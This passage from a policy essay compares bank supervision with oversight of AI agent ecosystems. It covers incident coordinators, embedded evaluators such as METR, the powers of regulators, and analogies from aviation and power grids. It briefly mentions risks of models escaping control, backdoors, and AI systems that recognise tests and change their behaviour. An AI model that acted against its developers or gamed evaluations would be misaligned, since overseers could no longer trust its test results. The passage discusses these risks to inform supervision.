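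These are good reasons to begin with internal systems, but the other four kinds of agent would mostly remain outside supervision. Mehta assumes that the major laboratories will comply and leaves rogue actors to other measures, such as export controls and checks built into chips. Supervising the main computing providers would help find agents running on rented chips, but not those on home computers.

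A perimeter that follows the frontier also might never cover an open-weight model that always stays four months behind, even as that model becomes far more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Mehta's separate danger thresholds don't depend on how far ahead other models are, so they could catch such a model, but only if its developer is inside the perimeter and tests it before release.

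### Leaving low-risk agents outside

Brunnermeier and colleagues defend leaving most small firms alone. They would supervise a hedge fund only if its failure could disrupt a key market, and would let it escape supervision by shrinking. Many funds would stay just below the size limit, which would be welcome because authorities could safely let funds of that size fail.

Leaving a firm unsupervised saves supervisors work only if the authorities are prepared to let it fail. In Britain in the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the main controls financed much of a property boom. When the market collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England felt it had to organise a rescue of the better ones, and a 1979 law brought all banks under supervision.

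Small firms can also cause a crisis by acting alike. Brunnermeier and colleagues would therefore require all but the tiniest firms with heavy short-term debt to report their risks and accept some limits on them, even if no single firm is important. Home agents are a harder case because each one is tiny, yet thousands may be identical.

An exemption for low-risk agents should depend on the number of copies as well as on what each one can do. If each exempt agent can spend $50 a day, a fault in 5,000 copies can cost at most $250,000 a day, which a country can easily absorb. With five million copies, the same limit allows a loss of $250 million a day. Banks could report the daily total for each type of agent they recognise, and the supervisor could lower the limit for new payments as that total grew.

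## Who would supervise an agent ecosystem

An authority that wants to lower the payment limit on five million home agents has to know their total spending and have the legal power to change the limit. Several bodies monitor the whole financial system, but most can only advise. In AI, various bodies have power over some developers or users, but none monitors the whole ecosystem.

### Five financial bodies and their record

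| Body | Members | Strongest power | Independence from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | Treasury secretary, heads of federal financial regulators, an insurance expert | Designate a nonbank financial company | Low: the Treasury secretary can block a designation |
| European Systemic Risk Board | EU central banks and supervisors, the European Commission | Recommend a measure that the recipient must take or explain why not | High, but it relies on the European Central Bank for support |
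| Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Bank of England officials, head of the FCA, outside experts, a Treasury official without a vote | Order the financial regulators to use certain tools | Fairly high, though Parliament decides which tools |
| Financial Stability Board | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of large economies | Publish recommendations | Low: finance ministries are members |
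| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors | Agree standards for members to write into national rules | Fairly high, but governments can delay the rules |

Advice can take years to produce results. In September 2008 investors rushed to withdraw from American money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these funds, but in August 2012 its chair could not get a majority of commissioners to support reform. That November the Financial Stability Oversight Council drafted recommendations for the SEC. If the Council had made them final, the SEC would have had to adopt them or explain in writing why it would not. The SEC passed its own reform in July 2014, almost six years after the run. Investors rushed to withdraw from some of these funds again in March 2020.

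The European board had a similar experience with housing. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about risks from house prices and mortgage debt. In September 2019 it sent six of them a stronger recommendation because they had not done enough.

The British committee has acted faster. In June 2014 it advised regulators to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new loans, and the limit took effect in October. The committee did not need to give an order, because the heads of both regulators were members. The comparison is a little unfair to the European board, which has to persuade about 30 governments instead of one.

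International bodies depend on their members to put decisions into effect. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the Board's decisions are not binding. The Basel Committee finished its main post-crisis reforms in December 2017 and wanted them in force by January 2022, but Britain postponed most of them until January 2027.

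Legal power doesn't help if supervisors hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### A stability board for technology

In 2023, Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running an AI company, proposed technoprudentialism, which is modeled on these financial bodies. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as identifying and reducing systemic risks to global stability in advance without stifling innovation. The paper describes macroprudential governance as operating "largely above normal politics", which overstates its independence from politics, given the delays to the Basel reforms.

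Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes a scientific panel to establish the facts about AI, and an arms-control regime in which the United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor advanced chips and data centres. It also proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to look for weaknesses and coordinate the response to crises. The board would work closely with large technology companies, which the proposal compares to systemically important banks.

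One World Trust, which promotes accountable global governance, supports all three ideas but doubts that they are complete. Its paper *Beyond the Paradox* warns that including technology companies could give them undue influence. It asks for a detailed plan to protect the bodies' independence and a way to enforce their decisions. It also notes that Bremmer and Suleyman want governance without gaps but propose no treaty to connect the three bodies. The paper's suggestion of exploring a world federal government is much less practical than its criticisms.

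The comparison with the Financial Stability Board has a further weakness. That board does not need legal powers because its members include authorities that can regulate banks in their own countries. In 2023, few authorities had similar powers over AI for a Geotechnology Stability Board to rely on. It would also have focused mainly on geopolitical threats, such as rogue groups using AI as a weapon, so it might have paid little attention to 600 companies whose purchasing agents share a model.

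### A public coordinator or private regulators

Mehta proposes a government coordinator that would receive warnings about AI systems used inside laboratories and make sure somebody acted on them. The warnings could come from a laboratory's own testers, contractors, independent researchers, or government evaluators. They would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden faults such as backdoors.

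The coordinator would judge how serious each warning was and check for similar problems at other laboratories. It would then pass the warning to one of four working groups, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan ready, such as to disconnect a model from the network or revoke people's access to it. The most severe cases would go to the National Security Council, which advises the US president.

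In Mehta's American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would assess them. Neither can force laboratories to report, so Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot and later make reporting a legal requirement. Other countries would have their own coordinators and use the same reporting format. Mehta thinks basic agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop laboratories from moving to avoid the rules.

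Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more decentralised system in 2023. As Mehta describes it, the government would license private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI developers. The government would audit these regulators and set the results that developers had to achieve. Competition could attract specialists whom a government office would struggle to hire.

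But if developers choose their regulator, they may choose a lenient one. Before 2008, the banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated them, and many bonds with the highest rating later collapsed. Government audits could limit such leniency, but only if officials understood AI well enough to recognise it.

Private regulators would also have an incomplete view. If the developers of models A, B and C each hired a different regulator, none of the regulators would see that A's customers were all relying on B as a backup. Mehta suggests that the private regulators could send their reports to the public coordinator, which would combine them. The coordinator would see the shared reliance on B only if the reports covered customers' backup plans, which Mehta's current format doesn't include.

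### Examiners inside the laboratories

Supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into his company similarly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from the research group METR had begun receiving access much like an employee's.

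CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how a model is built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's permission to publish.

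METR has a broader right to publish than bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. But examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order changes. METR has access because Anthropic chose to grant it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

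Financial conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory.

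OpenAI had made less progress by October, when it was still finalising contracts with assessors, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. American law protects bank employees who report possible violations to a regulator, and employees who talk to AI examiners would need similar protection.

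An examiner at one laboratory can't see what that laboratory's competitors have in common. The closest to a wider view is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The study examined the risk that agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It was voluntary, lasted about a month and did not cover customers' agents.

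Testing many agents together is also harder than testing one model. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation to the results (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Who holds which power in December 2026

| Body | Whom it can make provide information | What it can order |
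|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Fixes, restrictions or withdrawal of a model |
| CAISI (US) | Nobody | Nothing |
| US states | Frontier developers, under the laws of California, New York and Illinois | Mainly compliance with duties to publish or undergo audits |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | Nothing |
| National financial supervisors | Financial firms and, in some countries, designated technology suppliers | Changes at financial firms |
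| Financial Stability Board | Nobody | Nothing |

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers over developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. But the Office's powers concern models, so it has no general register of the agents built on them.

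In the United States, most federal influence over developers is informal. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord signalled no new regulation for now. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also begun investigating AI laboratories. The Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, but it isn't responsible for the stability of an agent ecosystem.

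Informal influence can still work. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyber attacks on banks in spring 2026, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of large banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reports that officials treated it as a systemic risk, and quotes a White House adviser as saying that Anthropic had agreed to delay the model's public release. The officials could give orders to the banks, but the delay depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In May, Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reported that bank supervisors had postponed some cyber examinations and that one regulator was trying out Mythos.

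Anthropic has asked for stronger laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Outside testers would check models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator. Testing for these four risks would not show what happens when thousands of companies depend on one model.

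The Financial Stability Board's work on agents covers only finance. Its final guidance of October 2026 contains 12 practices, all for individual firms. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), four concern governance by a firm's board and managers, and eight cover the use of an AI system from introduction to retirement.

The Board also limited the scope of its guidance. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the June draft was not intended as an international standard or designed for the risks of frontier models. In July the industry association GFMA (2026) asked the Board to keep the guidance based on principles and prevent its examples from becoming detailed rules. The final version nonetheless gave stronger advice on agents than the draft.

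Even together, these powers would do little in a case like the faulty update to model A. If A were sold in the EU, the AI Office could demand documents from its developer and might later restrict the model. Bank supervisors could ask banks about unusual payments. The UK AI Security Institute could test A if the developer agreed. But none of them would routinely know that 540 companies had chosen B as their backup, and none could order B's provider to reserve enough capacity for companies outside finance.

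### Choosing a structure and powers

A government could create one new agency or a council of existing regulators. A council would know each sector better than a new agency would, because a health regulator knows which agents a hospital can't do without and a bank regulator knows how payments work. But a council can spend years persuading the member responsible for a problem to act, as the case of the money market funds shows. A reasonable compromise is a council with its own permanent office, which would hold the dependency data and could act alone in an emergency.

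The office would need a short list of temporary orders it could issue. For up to 72 hours, it might require the developer of A to restore the previous version, or a gateway to lower the spending limit for A's agents. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that supervision after the event does not manage the risks of autonomous AI effectively. Their argument supports giving the office power to act during an incident. Less urgent matters, such as backup capacity, could follow the British model, in which the council includes the regulators that must carry out its advice.

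Deadlines matter as much as formal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test frontier models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. In the earlier example, where testers could clear only two of four models a quarter, the other two would be released untested. If developers had to wait for the tests, they would have a strong reason to support a larger testing budget.

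### Funding, staff and appeals

A levy could pay for the supervisor, so that it wouldn't depend on voluntary contributions from a few laboratories. One way to divide the levy is by the scores from the purchasing example. Under the connection weighting, a levy of $1 million would charge the developer of model A $230,000, the developer of model B $120,000, the developer of model C $40,000 and the payment gateway $280,000. The invoice library's share would be the remaining $330,000, but its volunteers have no money, so its 900 users would pay about $367 each.

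Funding a supervisor through a levy doesn't guarantee its independence. Fees from large banks fund the Office of Financial Research, which collects data for the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, but the Treasury still cut dozens of the office's staff in 2018. A law creating a supervisor for AI agents would therefore have to protect its budget from sudden cuts as well as provide the income.

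Staff would have to come partly from the companies under supervision, because few other people know how frontier models work. Mehta would let laboratory employees serve in the working groups for limited periods but exclude them from cases involving their employer. That exclusion may not be enough, because a decision on whether to halt model A could still involve an employee of model B's developer, whose employer would gain customers from the halt. Competitors' employees should be able to explain technical points but not vote on the halt.

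The supervisor would also need several kinds of data. Laboratory tests can find a fault in A, but only user reports can show who depends on A and what they would do without it. The permanent office should be able to combine the two, while council members normally see only totals.

An appeal that takes a year would be almost useless to a developer that replaces its models every few months. A court could review a 72-hour order within a week and award compensation if officials had acted without good reason. Designation is less urgent, so a company should be able to challenge it before the stricter duties begin.

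### Capture by companies and abuse by governments

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the companies it supervises. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, AI companies have similar influence without capturing an agency, because they choose the evaluators and largely set the terms of access. CNBC reports that critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Mehta's safeguards for a public regulator include a waiting period before officials can join a laboratory, publication of private meetings, rule-making panels with members from outside the industry, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims.

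A government could also misuse the supervisor. Mehta warns that officials could force laboratories to help intelligence services or put backdoors in their models. They could also inherit a reporting system that laboratories had joined voluntarily under a friendlier government. Mehta therefore proposes keeping model weights and user data out of the reports, letting courts review important decisions, and publishing accounts of how officials used the data. An oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society would watch the coordinator.

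Some of these safeguards conflict. Giving laboratories seats protects them from officials but also gives them influence over their own supervisor. A long waiting period makes it harder to hire experts who could check companies' claims. Secrecy protects a laboratory's designs but can hide a favour to the laboratory or a threat against it.

Separating the powers would ease some of these conflicts. Laboratories could have the right to see how officials used their data and to complain to a judge, but no vote on the rules. The office could publish every emergency order within a few days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

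Powers that a government could easily use to punish a company need the strongest safeguards against misuse. A regulator that knows how many companies use a model can do only limited harm to its developer, but one that can withdraw the model from the market could ruin the developer. An order to withdraw a model for more than 72 hours should therefore require a judge's approval and the votes of several regulators whom the president or prime minister can't dismiss at will.

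## Objections to the banking analogy as a whole

A supervisor with well-chosen powers could still fail if bank regulation is the wrong model for AI agents. Banks have audited accounts, share prices, owners and the backing of a central bank, and agents mostly lack these. Some economists doubt that macroprudential rules work well even for banks. Aviation, public health and several other fields have long experience of preventing widespread failures by other methods.

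### What bank supervision takes for granted

Supervision alone can't keep banks safe, because it depends on preconditions that supervisors control very little. The BIS core principles for banking supervision list six: sound economic policy, a framework for financial stability, public infrastructure (including independent courts, agreed accounting rules and outside auditors), arrangements for handling failing banks, a safety net, and market discipline.

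Mehta acknowledges that AI lacks much of what bank regulation relies on, including accounts to audit, market prices that reveal a laboratory's risk, and a lender of last resort. Mehta also points to the speed at which AI capability changes.

In a bank's accounts, assets equal debts plus capital. A bank that invents a $10 million loan must also invent $10 million of debt or capital, and an auditor can ask the supposed borrower whether the loan exists. There is no similar equation for a model's capability. This is a serious problem for scores like Mehta's ECAR, which depends on estimates of autonomy and reach, but much less of a problem for counts of dependence. If a furniture maker reports that its agent runs on model A, a supervisor can check that against the developer's customer list.

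The lack of market prices may be a bigger problem. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested which measures would have predicted bank failures in the 2008 crisis. The market value of a bank's shares relative to its assets explained about ten times as much as the official Basel capital ratio. An AI developer's share price is probably a better indicator of its sales than of whether its model misreads invoices.

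But prices gave poor warning of crises. *Why macropru can end up being procyclical* (Danielsson, Macrae and colleagues, 2016) notes that the European Central Bank's indicator of systemic stress averaged only 11% from 1999 to 2006, then 54% in 2008 and 2009. So although a supervisor of agents would lack a good way to tell weak firms from strong ones, bank supervisors never had a reliable early warning either.

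Mehta concludes that precautions matter more without a lender of last resort, the role a central bank plays for banks. That is right, but for the same reason, mistakes in those precautions would do more damage than in banking.

### Function without form

Mehta anticipates that a critic could put the objection more harshly and say that, without the preconditions, ratios and tiers would only look rigorous and would give false assurance. Mehta responds by proposing to copy the function of each banking tool but not its form. The scores would be provisional, and pilot exercises would show how to correct them.

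Some tools of bank regulation carry over well to AI. Large banks must write "living wills", which are plans for winding themselves up without a rescue. The AI equivalent is a plan for retiring or shutting down a dangerous model, and drawing it up would reveal who depends on that model. Such a plan doesn't require a share price or a lender of last resort.

The answer works less well for public disclosure. Banks publish their risks partly so that investors can charge weaker banks more. Mehta would have laboratories publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents, and expects scrutiny from the public and other laboratories to encourage compliance. But a customer such as a furniture maker can't easily tell whether a robustness score of 0.62 is a reason to worry. If customers and investors don't react to the figures, disclosure puts little pressure on the laboratory.

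The pilot exercises wouldn't show whether the scores predict harm either, because they would test only the reporting system. They would simulate events such as an insider stealing from a laboratory, then measure how quickly officials handled the warning, how many laboratories applied the fix and how long an intruder stayed inside. To test the scores, a supervisor would have to record them in advance and see whether models with worse scores later caused more harm, which could take years.

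The missing preconditions are therefore a good reason not to treat a capability score like a capital ratio, but a weak reason to reject dependency counts, shutdown plans or spare capacity. BIS takes a similar position on countries with weak courts or auditors. It says supervisors there should warn the government and adapt their methods, and that outside assessors may give them lower ratings.

### Who answers for an agent

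A bank's duties fall on a licensed company whose shareholders lose money if it fails. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same principle in model risk management, where a bank that uses a model bears the consequences of the model's errors. Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 40 boxes of screws instead of 40 screws. Model A misread the unit, the deployer's instructions included no check on quantities, the invoice library dropped a column, and the furniture maker let the agent spend $20,000 without approval. The model's developer, the deployer, the library's maintainers and the furniture maker could each have prevented the mistake, and each can blame the others.

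Mortgage lending had a similar problem before 2008. One company made the loan, another bundled it into securities, a third rated them, and investors took the losses. Regulators in the United States and the EU later required the companies behind such securities to keep at least 5% of the risk in most cases. A rule like this could make the developer of A pay 5% of its customers' losses from a shared fault. If the fault cost 600 companies $100,000 each, the developer would owe $3 million, and nobody would have to prove each of the other companies' share of the blame.

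Owners with money at stake are also a weaker safeguard than the objection assumes. Lehman's shareholders lost almost everything, and the prospect of that loss didn't stop the firm from taking the risks that ruined it.

Responsibility is also unclear in a banking crisis. In *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) rates official tasks by how suitable they are for AI, based partly on whether anyone can attribute responsibility for mistakes. He rates responsibility as clear in routine supervision of single banks, often unclear when a large bank fails, and "unclear even ex-post" in a global crisis. Some of the confusion about who is responsible for agents' mistakes would therefore arise in any system-wide failure.

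The objection is manageable within finance, because the bank answers to its supervisor for whatever its agent does, and under the BIS principles the supervisor can also see relevant records that the bank's suppliers hold. It is much stronger outside finance, because the furniture maker has no supervisor and no licence to lose. Most of the rules borrowed from banking would be hard to apply there until a law said which company answers for an agent.

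### Were banks easier to read?

A supervisor can look up a bank's loans and debts in its books, but has to infer an agent's behaviour from tests. Nagaraj and Lee see no banking equivalent of an AI system that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

Banking does have a parallel, although it is milder. Haldane and Madouros recall that American banks' regular filings became known as "call reports" in 1869 because officials called for them on surprise dates, to stop banks from tidying up their books beforehand. The practice never entirely stopped, and in 2008 Lehman used an accounting device to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter.

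Bank capital ratios became hard to check even when banks reported honestly. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, had only five risk weights, and a banker could work out the ratio with pen and paper. By 2012 a large bank might need several million calculations, many of them based on its own estimates. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets in 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the official capital ratios of the 37 were not significantly different from those of the other banks. Their leverage ratio, a cruder measure that ignores how risky each asset is, was 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

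So the books did contain a warning, but the official ratio hid it. Bank supervisors were still better off than supervisors of agents would be, because once somebody knew which figure to look at, it was available for every bank. No record shows what model A will do with a new invoice, although logs record what it did with earlier ones and testers can run copies of it as often as they like.

The opacity of AI agents is mainly a problem for rules that depend on predicting what an agent will do. A supervisor needs far less insight to enforce a spending cap, because the cap works even if no one understands why the agent wanted to make a purchase.

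### Doubts about macroprudential policy in banking

If macroprudential policy has failed in banking, there is little point in copying it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that its aims, such as "ensure financial stability", are too abstract to guide decisions. They also think the worst crises are almost by definition ones nobody foresaw, since supervisors would have prevented the others.

An agent supervisor could choose more concrete aims. For example, it could require that no more than 100 companies be unable to order after 24 hours in the stress test for purchasing agents. That deals with the first complaint, but the second remains, because a test covers only the failures somebody thought to include.

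Even the critics accept some macroprudential rules. Danielsson and colleagues say fixed rules have been very successful in preventing crises, and cite American restrictions from the 1930s on buying shares with borrowed money. They object mainly to officials trying to tighten rules in booms and relax them in busts. The indicators lag, and officials are slow to react to them. In 2007, for example, Japan restricted lending to property developers just as foreign lenders were pulling out. Banks that expect a restriction may also rush to lend before it takes effect. AI laboratories could likewise rush ahead if they expected a surge in capability to trigger stricter controls, a danger Mehta also recognises.

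Research on which tools worked gives some support to this distinction. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) combined more than 6,000 results from 58 studies and found significant effects on credit, but with large differences between tools. Simple comparisons can mislead, because governments tend to tighten when credit is already booming. Nier (2023), in slides for the International Monetary Fund, reports that recent studies which allow for this generally find large effects, especially from rules aimed at borrowers, such as limits on mortgages relative to income. By contrast, *Macro-Prudential Policies to Mitigate Financial System Vulnerabilities* (2014) found that countercyclical buffers did little and that some measures made downturns worse.

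A survey by SUERF (2023) describes evidence from emerging economies that macroprudential measures soften global financial shocks, but that each further tightening helps less. It also reports that these measures tend to reduce economic activity in the short run, but that later gains make up for the loss.

These findings are about credit, asset prices and growth, so they don't apply directly to AI agents. At most, they weakly suggest that a limit on each transaction is more likely to work than a buffer that officials have to adjust at the right moment. For a purchasing agent, such a limit would be a fixed cap on the size of an order.

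### Simple rules and scarce data

Haldane and Madouros also argue that complicated rules do badly when there is little data to base them on. They tried to predict failures among about 8,500 mostly small American banks. With data from only 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With data from 1,000, the model did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank held.

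Supervisors of agents have far fewer than 100 system-wide failures to learn from, so a simple count of the companies that depend on a node may be a better guide than a formula with several estimated factors.

Simple rules don't always work better than complex ones. Among the small banks, the official risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex rules may suit simple banks. Alternatively, these banks may already have had to meet a leverage limit and bought riskier assets to get around it. A leverage ratio doesn't measure how risky assets are. A company could similarly get around a dependency limit by splitting one service into several that all fail together.

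Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that Haldane wanted structural reform of the banks in exchange for simpler rules and lighter oversight, so he wasn't offering simplicity as a form of deregulation, either. For agents, the equivalent reform might be a limit on how many critical users can rely on one model. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend limiting shared dependence in advance.

### Rules that make everyone alike

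Common rules can create the correlation they are supposed to reduce. Danielsson and colleagues warn that applying Basel-style rules to every financial firm pushes them towards similar investments. The ten banks that sold bonds together were following the same capital rule.

Mehta's proposal has this problem. It lists shared safety tests among the links between laboratories that officials should watch, but its Alignment Robustness Score would come from a standing set of tests. If every laboratory had to pass the same set, the score would create such a link.

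In the earlier example, models A, B and C each failed independently on 1% of days, so all three failed together on about one day in a million. Suppose a compulsory test then leads the developers to fix the faults it can find, and each model fails on only 0.5% of days. That 0.5% includes the 0.2% of days on which a blind spot the models now share makes all three fail. The average number of failed agents drops from 10 a day to 5, and the share of days on which any model fails drops from 3% to about 1.1%, but all 1,000 agents now fail together on one day in 500.

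Each developer could truthfully report that its model had become twice as reliable. Whether the companies are better off depends on how much worse it is for everyone to fail at once, and a supervisor who looked only at the scores would not consider this.

One remedy is to keep a common pass mark but vary the tests, for instance by drawing different tests for each developer and hiring evaluators who use different methods. This would make it harder for the supervisor to rank the models, but that drawback is acceptable where many companies depend on them. The objection also applies only to rules that require everyone to do the same thing. A rule requiring some of A's users to choose a fallback other than B makes the companies less alike.

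### Models from other fields

System-wide failure also occurs outside finance, and each field starts from a different idea of where it comes from. Haldane himself compared the collapse of Lehman to the SARS epidemic in a 2009 speech, and suggested giving priority to the system's "super-spreaders".

| Field | Assumed source of failure | Main remedy | Example with purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
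| Aviation | A defect or error that will recur | Investigate accidents and ground the aircraft type | A faulty update to model A |
| Epidemic control | One case infects others | Detect, isolate and immunise | A false message about an urgent payment |
| Power grids | The loss of one part overloads the rest | Spare capacity and planned disconnection | A's users overwhelm model B |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker finds a weakness | Share warnings, fix and contain | A backdoor in the invoice library |
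| Liability | Someone doesn't pay for the harm they cause | Damages | An owner skips a $5,000 precaution |
| Banking | Sound firms react in the same way | Buffers and system-wide tests | Agents all withdraw deposits at once |

Aviation is the closest match for a fault in a shared model. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after the same software pushed their noses down, and authorities around the world grounded the type. Dario Amodei's proposal for an agency that could withdraw a dangerous model follows this example. However, aviation investigators have visible crashes to learn from, while a model may misread invoices for weeks before anyone notices.

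Epidemic control suits contagion and gives a supervisor a target, which is to bring the branching ratio below 1. In the earlier example, where false messages raised the ratio to 1.1, the supervisor would have to protect a little over 9% of agents at random. At a ratio of 2, it would be just over half. The supervisor could protect fewer agents by starting with the best-connected ones, but would need to know which ones they were.

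Perhaps the most useful rule for common exposure is the "N−1" standard for power grids, under which operators run a grid so that it can lose any single major component without a wider blackout. A supervisor could apply this to agents by testing the loss of one node at a time. The system in the stress-test example fails when A is lost, because B would need a capacity of 840 instead of 700 unless some of the companies had another plan. The rule doesn't require market prices or an estimate of how likely A is to fail, so it avoids several objections to the banking model.

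The comparison with a power grid has two weaknesses. First, nobody can see and control AI agents the way operators can see and control a grid. Second, failures don't always come one at a time. In the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, several lines failed while a software fault was silencing the alarms in one company's control room.

Cybersecurity assumes an intelligent opponent, which banking rules mostly don't. Nagaraj and Lee regard this as one of the main breaks in the analogy, since an attacker, unlike a recession, can study defences and look for a way around them. Mehta's proposal already goes beyond finance here by adapting its coordinator and working groups from a 2024 Federation of American Scientists (FAS) design for a warning system, though it models its buffers, disclosure rules and shutdown plans on Basel.

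The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for relying heavily on liability, with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This would give developers a reason to look for dangers that regulators had not thought of. Proving who caused the harm and making them pay are familiar problems with liability. It can also clash with the aviation model, because people speak less freely to investigators if their words may later be used against them in a lawsuit. American law therefore keeps the official accident reports out of claims for damages.

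Bank supervision is the only one of the six fields that has much to offer when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking. If thousands of agents move their owners' savings out of a bank within minutes, an accident investigator would find no defect, an epidemiologist no infection and a court no wrongdoing by any one owner. Bank supervisors have dealt with runs like this for more than a century, although never at that speed.
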